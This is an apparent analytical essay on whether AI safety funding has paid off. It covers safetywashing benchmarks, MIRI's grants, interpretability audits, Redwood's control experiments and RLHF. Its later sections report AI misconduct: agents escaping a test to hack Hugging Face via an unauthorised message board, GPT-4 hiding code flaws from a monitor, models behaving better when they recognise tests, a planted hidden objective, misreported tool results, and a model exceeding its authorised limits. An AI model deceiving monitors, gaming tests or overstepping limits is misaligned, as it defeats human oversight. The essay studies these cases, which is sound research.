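Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Using training compute in place of the capabilities score gave similar results, with correlations of 83% for TruthfulQA and 92% for QuALITY. The negative correlations are more worrying for safety because those measures got worse as AI progressed. More capable chat models repeated users' opinions more often and contained more information that could help someone build a weapon.

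The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of test. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, on which lower is better and which has two parts:

Brier score = (squared gap between confidence and accuracy) + (accuracy × (1 − accuracy))

Each part is an average over the model's different levels of confidence. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. The first part is therefore zero for both. But the second part is 0.09 for the 90% model and 0.24 for the 60% model, which makes the less accurate model look much worse calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation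 fell to 20%.

The high correlations could also reflect safety training, if the companies with the most capable models do the most of it. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by testing base models, which have not yet gone through the training that turns them into chatbots. Among these, TruthfulQA scores still had a 70% correlation with capability and MT-Bench scores 64%, so safety training can't explain most of the pattern for those two benchmarks.

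A high correlation can even be a sign of success. If researchers invented a technique that made models harder to trick as they grew, and every leading company adopted it, resistance to tricks would begin to rise with capability. Ren and colleagues accept this and say that researchers could then move on to other problems. Their method identifies scores that are likely to improve without further safety work, but it doesn't show whether past safety work is the reason they improve. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is useful, since random scores would also have one.

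The sample was also small. With 26 models, Discrim-Eval's 33% correlation is statistically compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to above 60%. That range treats the models as independent, but models from the same company are not, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### What became of the benchmarks

Some benchmarks that were treated as measures of safety have since been treated as measures of capability. Ren and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, as a measure of alignment and found a 62% correlation with capability. A year later, *PropensityBench* (2025) used the site's ratings as its measure of capability. In a later system card, the report a company publishes alongside a model, Anthropic listed GPQA with the performance tests rather than in the chapter on safeguards.

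The same card still includes BBQ, a test of social bias. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the half with ambiguous questions had a −37% correlation with capability, while scores on the half whose questions contain enough information to answer had a 77% correlation. They criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results from the second half as evidence of safety, although BBQ's creators had included that half only for comparison.

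HarmBench, which supplied the harmful requests for the jailbreak tests, is also still in use. The original test combined each request with 16 methods of attack. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page in a Stanford catalogue of AI tests, describes a leaderboard in which models receive the requests without the attacks. The page marks the test as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models.

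The Center for AI Safety has mostly followed its own researchers' advice. In late 2025 it began ranking models on six tests of risky behaviour, including MACHIAVELLI, a calibration measure and MASK, which checks whether pressure can make a model lie. None of the six is among the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues found to track capability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on general ability and ninth on safety.

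*PropensityBench*, which tests whether models will choose harmful tools to finish a task, also found little connection between capability and safety, with a correlation of about 0.10. Carefully chosen tests can therefore measure something other than capability, but Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that they measure safety in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They ran benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models and found that the tests ranked the same models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. But it came last at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge, in which models review records of what agents did. A model can do well on AgentHarm either by refusing the task or by lacking the skill to finish it.

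R-Judge's main score also has a flaw. A program that labelled every record "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that produced usable answers. The main score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of only 0.16. The method used in *Safetywashing* would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the benchmark, depending on which of these two measures was used.

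Early results from a few models can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge scores across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Few benchmark researchers check whether a result could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

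### Judgement, adoption and lists of successes

When tests can no longer measure a model's risk, people rely on judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, that the model had saturated Anthropic's formal safety tests and that the company had released it largely on the basis of its own impressions. A company's staff know their model best, but they also work for the organisation that wants to release it.

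Outside experts have different biases. A panel of independent reviewers graded companies' safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI, and a grade for a company's practices can't show which research improved them. Most experts on alignment research do it for a living, which gives them a reason to think well of it, but they still disagree sharply. One contributor to a forum popular with alignment researchers wrote that most current alignment work is useless, but added that the same is true of most work in any field.

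Companies are most likely to adopt research that also improves their products, so judging grants by adoption would favour work that companies had reason to do anyway. It would also penalise work on dangers that are still years away. Adoption does look more objective, because a company has to spend money and staff time to change its training.

Funders often rely on lists of successes. In his letter, Berger describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project with five fellows. The project became MATS, a training programme that reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This self-reported figure doesn't show where those people would have worked otherwise. Coefficient's technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, and a funder making hundreds of grants could have a few striking successes whether its overall record was good or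 poor.

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) argues that Coefficient, where he worked for two and a half years, has a strong record of starting organisations that wouldn't otherwise exist. He says many of the most impressive examples he knows of are too sensitive to share, and jokes that readers will have to trust him. He may be right, since successful work with governments or companies is often confidential. But he was writing to persuade people to become grantmakers, and outsiders can't check the examples he withholds.

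### Looking back at old grants

A retrospective review is meant to avoid this selection by starting from the grants, whatever their results. Open Philanthropy published one about its part in the 2015 grant round that the Future of Life Institute ran with Musk's money. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, sat on the review panel on Open Philanthropy's behalf. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those received grants.

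Open Philanthropy's staff believed that the 10 would have failed without his support, but they weren't certain, and their notes didn't record what had happened to two of them. The review is unusual in trying to estimate what would have happened otherwise, but it relied on the memories of people judging their own organisation's influence. The net gain is also smaller than the four extra grants, because some of the money would have gone to other proposals. The benefit is the difference in quality between the winners and the projects they displaced, which a count of proposals can't measure.

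When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it planned informal reviews each year and a more thorough one after three years. It would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be reducing the risks from advanced AI, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping. Magnuson (2022) searched for the three-year review and couldn't find it, as he reported in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?* He also found no later grants to OpenAI and guessed that the funder had been disappointed. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had taken on a profit-making structure in 2019 and could raise money elsewhere, which would be a reason not to renew the grant even if it had gone well.

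Smaller funders sometimes publish what grantees say about themselves. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, from a grant programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a team that had worked on statistics for clinical trials. The team received more money from the FTX Future Fund, improved its method, then switched to AI safety after GPT-4 appeared. Two of its members later worked at Anthropic on interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model. If that research proves important, the two funders' share of the credit will be hard to judge, because both gave their money to improve drug trials.

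Grantmakers are already short of time, and reviews like these leave them less for assessing new proposals. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time, and he says promising proposals waited or failed because nobody could assess them. But a funder that never reviews its past grants can't tell which of its grantmakers choose well, and this matters more when each of them directs tens of millions of dollars a year.

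The director of the Center for AI Policy, whose group lost out on much of this funding, wanted funders to score applications against written criteria. He had used such a system for homelessness services, where a programme earned points for results such as providing as many apartments as it had promised. One grantmaker worried that if meetings earned points, advocacy groups would hold useless ones. Awarding points to alignment research for higher benchmark scores would be a similar mistake, because a more capable model would be enough to raise the score on about half of the benchmarks in *Safetywashing*.

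Predictions made in advance are harder to exploit. Longview says its grant recommendations include quantitative forecasts of key outcomes. A funder could publish such forecasts, for example a 30% chance that a leading company will use a method within two years, and later report how many came true. That would test its judgement about adoption and perhaps about model behaviour. But no one could check a forecast about the chance of catastrophe in time to guide the next grant.

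## What the main research programmes have delivered

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the few alignment groups whose leaders have written that their main research failed. Funders have also paid for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and for independent groups that test AI models and investigate accidents. AI companies now use results from both, but researchers disagree about how much those results will help with more capable systems.

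### Mathematical theory at MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem. In 2013 it shifted its main effort to technical research, under a programme called Agent Foundations.

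The programme tried to describe mathematically how an ideal reasoner would think and act. With such a theory, developers could design a powerful AI they understood, instead of training one and hoping it turned out well.

Much of the work concerned logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but a real computer doesn't have time to work all of that out. The trillionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, yet a program that hasn't calculated it should presumably give each digit from 0 to 9 a 10% chance. MIRI wanted a general rule for choosing probabilities like these.

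MIRI's best-known method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, logical induction (2016), treats the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The prices count as reasonable if no fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited sum. MIRI's researchers proved that a computer program can set prices that meet this standard, although the program is far too slow to use.

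### The 2016 review and the grants that followed

Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's Agent Foundations research in 2016. MIRI chose five papers and results from the previous 18 months, including its then unpublished work on logical induction. Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

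The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading models.

MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and expected to spend up to $2 million in 2016, so it spent roughly $2.5 million over 18 months. The five items were only part of its work, and Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, so it would be unfair to compare that sum with the cost of a graduate student. One paper also impressed its outside reviewer, who thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it.

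MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. This prediction is weak evidence in MIRI's favour, since a group doing poor work could have made it too. A better reason to doubt the reviewers' judgement is that Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. He may have understood the work better than the others, or he may have been more sympathetic because he had collaborated with MIRI.

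Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It wasn't confident in its own assessment, and it credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and drawing other people into the field. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

| Year | General support | Period | Main published reason |
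|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | one year | MIRI's wider influence, and doubt about the negative reviews |
| 2017 | $3.75M | three years | one very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2.65M | two years | combined judgement of a committee |
| 2020 | $7.70M | two years | combined judgement of the same committee |

These grants total $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* that an outstanding machine learning researcher had praised logical induction. It remained sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

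Open Philanthropy published shorter explanations as its grants to MIRI grew. It explained the $500,000 grant in thousands of words and planned a more thorough reassessment after two years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) has three short paragraphs, which refer readers to the earlier arguments and the committee's judgement. Open Philanthropy's explanation of the $7.7 million grant is about as brief. MIRI expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years, and $1.46 million of the new grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX (MIRI, 2020).

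### The project that failed

By 2020, MIRI was working mainly on a line of research that it had begun in 2017 and kept mostly secret. The researchers were looking for a way to build AI that would be easier to align because it didn't depend on gradient descent, the process that trains a neural network through small, repeated adjustments.

Eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main focus. Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

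His statement doesn't confirm the 2016 reviews, because the reviewers had studied Agent Foundations, which continued on a smaller scale. In 2020 MIRI's researchers published new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning when every hypothesis considered may be wrong. Also in 2020, the *Journal of Applied Logics* published a paper that grew out of one of the drafts reviewed in 2016.

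The cost of the secret project is unclear. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, peaking in 2020 (Vermeer, 2024, *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*). It therefore spent at least $13 million in 2019 and 2020 together, but that also paid for its other research, administration and moving staff during the pandemic.

MIRI said its approach had failed but didn't publish most of the work, so other researchers couldn't see much of what it had tried and were less able to avoid repeating it. Critics also couldn't tell whether the unpublished work contained dangerous insights or little of substance.

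### Whether the money was wasted

The failure of MIRI's research is almost no evidence about whether Open Philanthropy chose well, because a grant can be worth making even when it is very likely to fail. At $5,000 a life, $14.6 million would have saved about 2,900 people through GiveWell's recommended charities. If MIRI's research had a 1% chance of success, it would have matched that in expectation if success lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.0036 percentage points, counting only people alive today. That is a modest requirement for research that was meant to solve alignment.

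Open Philanthropy's decision looks much worse if the chance of success was one in a million. To justify the decision, success would then have had to lower the risk by about 36 percentage points, and most people think the total risk is smaller than that. Open Philanthropy never published a number for its "nontrivial chance", so nobody can check which of these odds it had in mind. The reviewers' doubts about the relevance of MIRI's work to deep learning have also held up well. Deep learning produced all the leading AI models of the past decade, and none of their developers builds them from MIRI's theories.

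MIRI had other effects, which Open Philanthropy had cited as reasons to fund it. Evan Hubinger, who was doing alignment research at MIRI in 2020, now leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for Redwood Research and other groups. Hubinger might have reached Anthropic by another route, and someone else might have found Redwood an office, so only part of the benefit counts as a return on the grants.

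### From research to persuasion

MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and started moving toward policy and communications in 2023. It announced in its 2024 strategy update that these would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, while politicians and the public had responded to their warnings better than they had expected. They now wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

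One dissenting staff member thought research was still what MIRI did best and wanted it to develop safety standards that regulators could use. A commenter on the announcement thought the change would do harm because it would discourage people from technical work and gain MIRI little political influence.

The prediction about influence now looks wrong. MIRI (2025) reported that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, had become a *New York Times* bestseller. According to Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the book persuaded Greg Casar, a member of Congress, to take the risk of extinction seriously. In autumn 2026, about six members of Congress dropped in on a meeting Soares had arranged with one of them. By then the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic researcher's resignation had alarmed many politicians, so the book accounts for only part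 of this interest.

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser fell short of its $6 million target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). In early 2026 one donor gave the missing $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. His gift equals about two-thirds of everything Open Philanthropy granted MIRI for general support between 2016 and 2020. MIRI no longer expects alignment research to succeed in time. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked which past projects had been clear successes, which had been reasonable failures, and what they showed about the team's ability to carry out new ones. Those are sensible questions for a donor to ask, because a poor record in mathematics is weak evidence about a group's ability to write a bestseller or negotiate a treaty.

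### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers hope to detect a dangerous model even when it recognises a safety test and behaves well. If people could read the model's internal calculations, they might find aims that its behaviour does not show.

Reading them is hard because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One popular remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of simpler parts:

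x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of numbers inside the model at one moment. Each d is a pattern, called a feature, that may correspond to an idea, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for reproducing x inaccurately and for using many features at once, so most f values end up at zero. Researchers read the text that activates each feature and work out what it seems to represent.

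Anthropic used this method in 2024 to find millions of features in one of its Claude models. One corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened that feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which was good evidence that the feature affected what the model did.

Nobody knows what interpretability research has cost. One compilation of public grants up to mid-2026 attributed only about $1 million to it, but much of the work is done inside AI companies or under grants for general support. McAleese assumed that Anthropic spends $600,000 a year per employee. At that rate, a company team of 20 would cost $12 million a year, excluding any unusual computing costs.

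### Segerie's critique and DeepMind's change of course

In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, attacked the case for this spending in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Segerie went through the many ways supporters had said the research might prevent a disaster, and argued that most were unlikely to work or that other methods would achieve the same thing more easily.

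Segerie was especially doubtful that interpretability could detect deception. A model might have no single component for deceiving people. Each step in its reasoning could look harmless, and the deception might appear only when the steps combined in a particular situation, so someone who understood every part separately could still miss it. He also worried that partial understanding would give companies false confidence, and that interpretability was attracting too many of the field's young researchers.

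Others value interpretability because it aims at a fundamental understanding of how models work. One forum contributor wrote that interpretability and agent foundations were roughly the only two parts of AI safety that seemed reliably good. On this view, methods that only improve the behaviour of current models could stop working without anyone knowing why.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from a test of the practical value of sparse autoencoders, which convert a model's activity into readable features. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detector hadn't seen in training. A simpler tool called a linear probe did better. A probe multiplies each number inside the model by a weight and adds up the results, with weights chosen from labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests.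 Converting the activity into features first had apparently lost useful information.

The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it described a broader change, from trying to explain everything a model does to working on specific safety problems where it could measure progress.

This supports Segerie's complaint that researchers had pursued understanding without checking whether it was useful. But a linear probe also reads a model's internal activity, so the result counts against one method more than against the whole field. Because DeepMind published its experiments, other groups could use them to reconsider their own plans, which they could not do with MIRI's secret project.

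### Interpretability in audits

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim. They taught it that the systems used to score AI answers had certain biases, then trained it to exploit them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

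The fourth team could only talk to the model, so the experiment suggests that auditors benefit from deeper access. It is weaker evidence that interpretability helps, because the successful teams also had the training data and behavioural methods worked too. The researchers had planted the aim, and a model that developed one on its own might hide it differently.

Interpretability was harder to replace in Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that often recognised when it was being tested. Researchers found internal patterns associated with this recognition and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good results had depended partly on that recognition. Questioning the model or observing its behaviour could not have shown this as directly.

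Anthropic used interpretability again in its 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, for example to study why the model sometimes misreported the results a software tool had returned. Such work shows that interpretability has practical uses, which critics had denied. Segerie's objection about deception still stands, because none of these audits has shown that the tools would find a capable model's deliberate, well-hidden plan.

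Anthropic paid for much of this work. Philanthropists can claim some credit for training interpretability researchers and supporting early projects, but Anthropic had its own reasons to learn why its products get facts wrong.

### Outside testers and the Hugging Face breach

METR, a nonprofit founded by Beth Barnes, tests what AI agents can do without human help and is best known for measuring the length of the tasks they can complete. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several philanthropists. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a similar expansion at another independent group, whose main supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

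Redwood Research has become known for AI control, the study of how people could safely use a model that might be working against them. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million over 18 months, and Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025.

In Redwood Research's best-known control experiment, GPT-4 played the part of a model trying to deceive its users. The researchers asked it to write computer programs and sometimes to hide a flaw in them that an attacker could use later. A weaker model that they trusted gave each program a suspicion score, and people checked only the most suspicious ones. The method is meant to make sabotage hard to get away with, without improving GPT-4's aims, so it could be useful if alignment research fails or takes too long.

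Redwood's experience with models that work against their users became relevant in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to investigate. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, published a joint report on 26 August.

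They described how the agents had organised the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. They concluded that the agents seemed more interested in finding out how the test was scored than in stealing the answers. This is useful for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't remove the motive.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the investigation to Coefficient's $36 million grant. The grant supports all of Redwood's work, so the full amount can't be counted as the cost of the report. But it helped keep a specialist team available outside the AI companies, eight months before anyone knew there would be a breach to investigate.

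OpenAI published its own report, and a commercial security firm could have traced the attack through computer records. But a firm that relied on OpenAI for business would have had a reason to be gentle, and few such firms have studied why AI agents deceive people. The grants therefore probably paid for a better explanation than the public would otherwise have had. They did not pay for the discovery of the breach, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack and OpenAI traced it to its own agents before the outside investigators published anything.

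The investigators also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. A company can deny outside evaluators access, limit what they see or ignore their advice, and a philanthropic grant gives them no power to prevent this. Their work reduces risk only if a company, a government or the public acts on what they find.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* gives a hostile account of the same report, describing a premeditated campaign in which researchers, donors and advocacy groups used the breach to win support for slowing AI development. Its evidence includes shared funders, past jobs, political donations and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum. These connections show that many of the people involved belong to the same circles, but not that anyone planned the campaign in advance or that the investigators got the facts wrong. The Review credits the investigation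 with giving technical support to calls for a slowdown, so it agrees with the funders that the report mattered.

### Wentworth's post-mortem

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of how agents work, argued in December 2024 that most alignment researchers study problems on which they can make progress and avoid the ones that must be solved before AI becomes much smarter than people. In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*, he compared them to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because it is too dark to search where he dropped them.

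Wentworth thought the way the field grows made this worse. Researchers who choose easy problems soon have results to show funders, so they get grants, hire people and teach newcomers to work on similar problems. Someone who spends three years on a harder problem may have nothing to show and leave. The field can end up neglecting its central problem even if everyone acts sensibly. Wentworth wanted the field to recruit people with stronger technical backgrounds who could work on hard questions without an established method.

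*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had already made the same complaint. It estimated that there were only about 300 alignment researchers in the world, and described most of their work as too abstract, only loosely relevant or likely to fail on superhuman systems.

The field has moved in the direction Wentworth describes. In a compilation of 323 events in its history, such as new organisations, papers and grants, work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events before 2014 to 6% since 2024. The 67% is based on only nine events, and older activity is harder to trace, but the change is large. Researchers may also have had good reasons to leave theory, both because it wasn't producing anything, as MIRI's record suggests, and because capable models finally gave them something to experiment on.

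Wentworth's argument depends on the claim that success with current models is weak evidence about superintelligence. A contributor to *PSA*, a forum discussion about how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent systems, supported this claim by arguing that people who want to align today's models will naturally choose methods that rely on the models being weak, since those are the easiest to find. Human supervision, for example, works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones.

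The forum contributor who wrote in 2026 that most current alignment work is useless also claimed that additional technical work is quite unlikely to make a big difference. The second claim matters more to donors because it counts against new grants, whereas a hits-based funder already expects most projects to fail. The contributor thought most of the good came from helping people understand AI and its risks, and from tools that might help governments and companies coordinate. MIRI's leaders reached much the same conclusion.

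### Growing optimism and its critics

Other researchers have become much more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at FAR.AI and Redwood, left his safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

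One reason for the optimism is that models have turned out to understand human values fairly well. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn them, since the most impressive systems at the time learned by trial and error in games. Chatbots instead learn from huge amounts of human writing, and so absorb a good deal about what people consider helpful or cruel. Another reason is that AI has improved in many small steps. Garriga-Alonso argues that this means no single new model will suddenly become powerful enough to take over, so developers can learn from their mistakes and try again.

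Alignment donors deserve little credit for either development. Companies trained models on human writing to make them more capable, and models improved gradually because training better ones takes time and a great deal of money. If these two developments account for most of the fall in Dalrymple's estimate, it could have fallen by more than 30 percentage points even if no alignment grant had made a difference.

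Alignment researchers can claim more credit for two other developments. One is deliberately building models that misbehave, so that researchers can study failures and test remedies safely. Hubinger values these models because they let researchers test a method and improve it. The other is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise models more capable than they are. Greenblatt says basic versions have worked better than he expected, though developers have put less effort into them than he had hoped.

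Greenblatt and Hubinger still expect the hardest part to come when models become much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, describes today's work as alignment "on easy mode". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. The disagreement with Garriga-Alonso is mostly about whether lessons from today's models will still apply to much more capable ones, and how many mistakes developers can survive.

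Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks safe AI is possible but doesn't expect companies to build it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standards for dangers such as nuclear reactors. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce it to 7%. If he is right, more money is still valuable, but its value depends partly on governments.

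### Automated researchers and a shelved model

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems that carry out research themselves had mitigated ten alignment failures. If such systems become reliable, alignment research will depend less on scarce experts and more on computing power. That shift was the hope behind OpenAI's Superalignment team, and it would change what donors should fund.

Researchers can say they have mitigated a failure only if they can measure it, so the study is encouraging mainly about problems people already know how to recognise. It can't show whether AI would find a failure nobody had thought to look for. Wentworth's complaint also applies to automated research, because a system rewarded for visible progress will also work on the problems where progress is easiest, and will do so faster. If the automated researcher is misaligned, people may also struggle to tell when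 its work is subtly wrong.

In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

For optimists, this is how a safety process should work. OpenAI tested for a dangerous behaviour, found it before the public release and gave up the income from a new model. The case for iteration requires companies to do this, and a company without such tests might have released the model on schedule.

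Pessimists can point out that one of the world's richest AI companies, with years of alignment research to draw on, trained a model it couldn't trust to obey basic limits. The tests detected the problem but didn't fix it. The model also overstepped openly enough to be caught, so catching it offers little reassurance that tests would expose a model that behaves well only while people are watching. This fits Wentworth's view that researchers have become better at measuring and reducing familiar failures than at building systems that reliably have the right goals.

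A third interpretation is that the research mattered less, because the tests gave OpenAI a reason for caution but outside pressure made it act. OpenAI made the decision two months after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face breach, while under intense political and public scrutiny. A year earlier, it might have released the same model despite the same test results.

Philanthropists can claim only indirect credit for the decision, since OpenAI ran the tests itself. The METR and Redwood report may have added to the pressure, and grants may have funded the training of some of the people who designed tests of this kind. A repair of the model would be more revealing if OpenAI explained which methods made it stay within its limits. Outsiders could then check whether those methods came from funded alignment research or the company's own product work, or simply restricted what the model could reach.

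## Whether alignment research has sped up AI

Safety research has a capability externality when it unintentionally makes AI more capable or easier to sell. For instance, if OpenAI found a way to keep GPT-6.1 Astra within its limits, the model would be safer, but OpenAI could also start selling it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of truthfulness, which many people treat as a safety goal, although a more truthful model is predictably more capable.

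Some critics think alignment spending has been harmful because it sped up AI progress, leaving less time to prepare for dangerous systems. They make three charges, each of which needs its own evidence: that the spending produced methods that improved AI products, that it provided money and introductions that helped AI companies get started, and that it offered reassurance that let companies release risky systems sooner.

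### How human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual example of an alignment method that improved a product. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. At that stage it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers usually train it next on good answers written by people. RLHF then adds three steps:

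1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores usually have this meaning:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

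Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. In the last step, developers also penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, it tends to find strange answers that score well only because the reward model makes mistakes.

RLHF appealed to alignment researchers because most people can recognise a considerate answer even though nobody can write a formula for one. It appealed to companies because a model that follows instructions and avoids offensive replies is much easier to sell. A serious weakness for both purposes is that people reward answers that look right, including some that are wrong.

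### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, where Dario Amodei managed him. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, built a team there that completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Other OpenAI staff later turned the method into products, and the company released ChatGPT in November 2022.

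Two months later, Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had never expected simple RLHF to be enough for very capable systems, but more ambitious methods use the same parts. In one such method, debate, AI systems argue in front of a human judge and learn from the verdict. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study its failures and fix them.

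Christiano argued that the work had not sped up AI much. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF made little difference to profits at the time, and companies would have developed it themselves once it became valuable. He also argued that safety researchers' accidental contribution to AI progress was probably small in general, because they were a small fraction of the people working on AI and were not trying to make it more capable.

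He also doubted that slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful would do much good. He thought people would underestimate what the models could do, then invest suddenly when they found out, making progress more abrupt. He expected most useful safety research to happen on systems close to being dangerous, so he valued slowing early progress less than keeping progress gradual once systems neared that point.

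In a later footnote, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, but he called both wild guesses.

### Days or weeks

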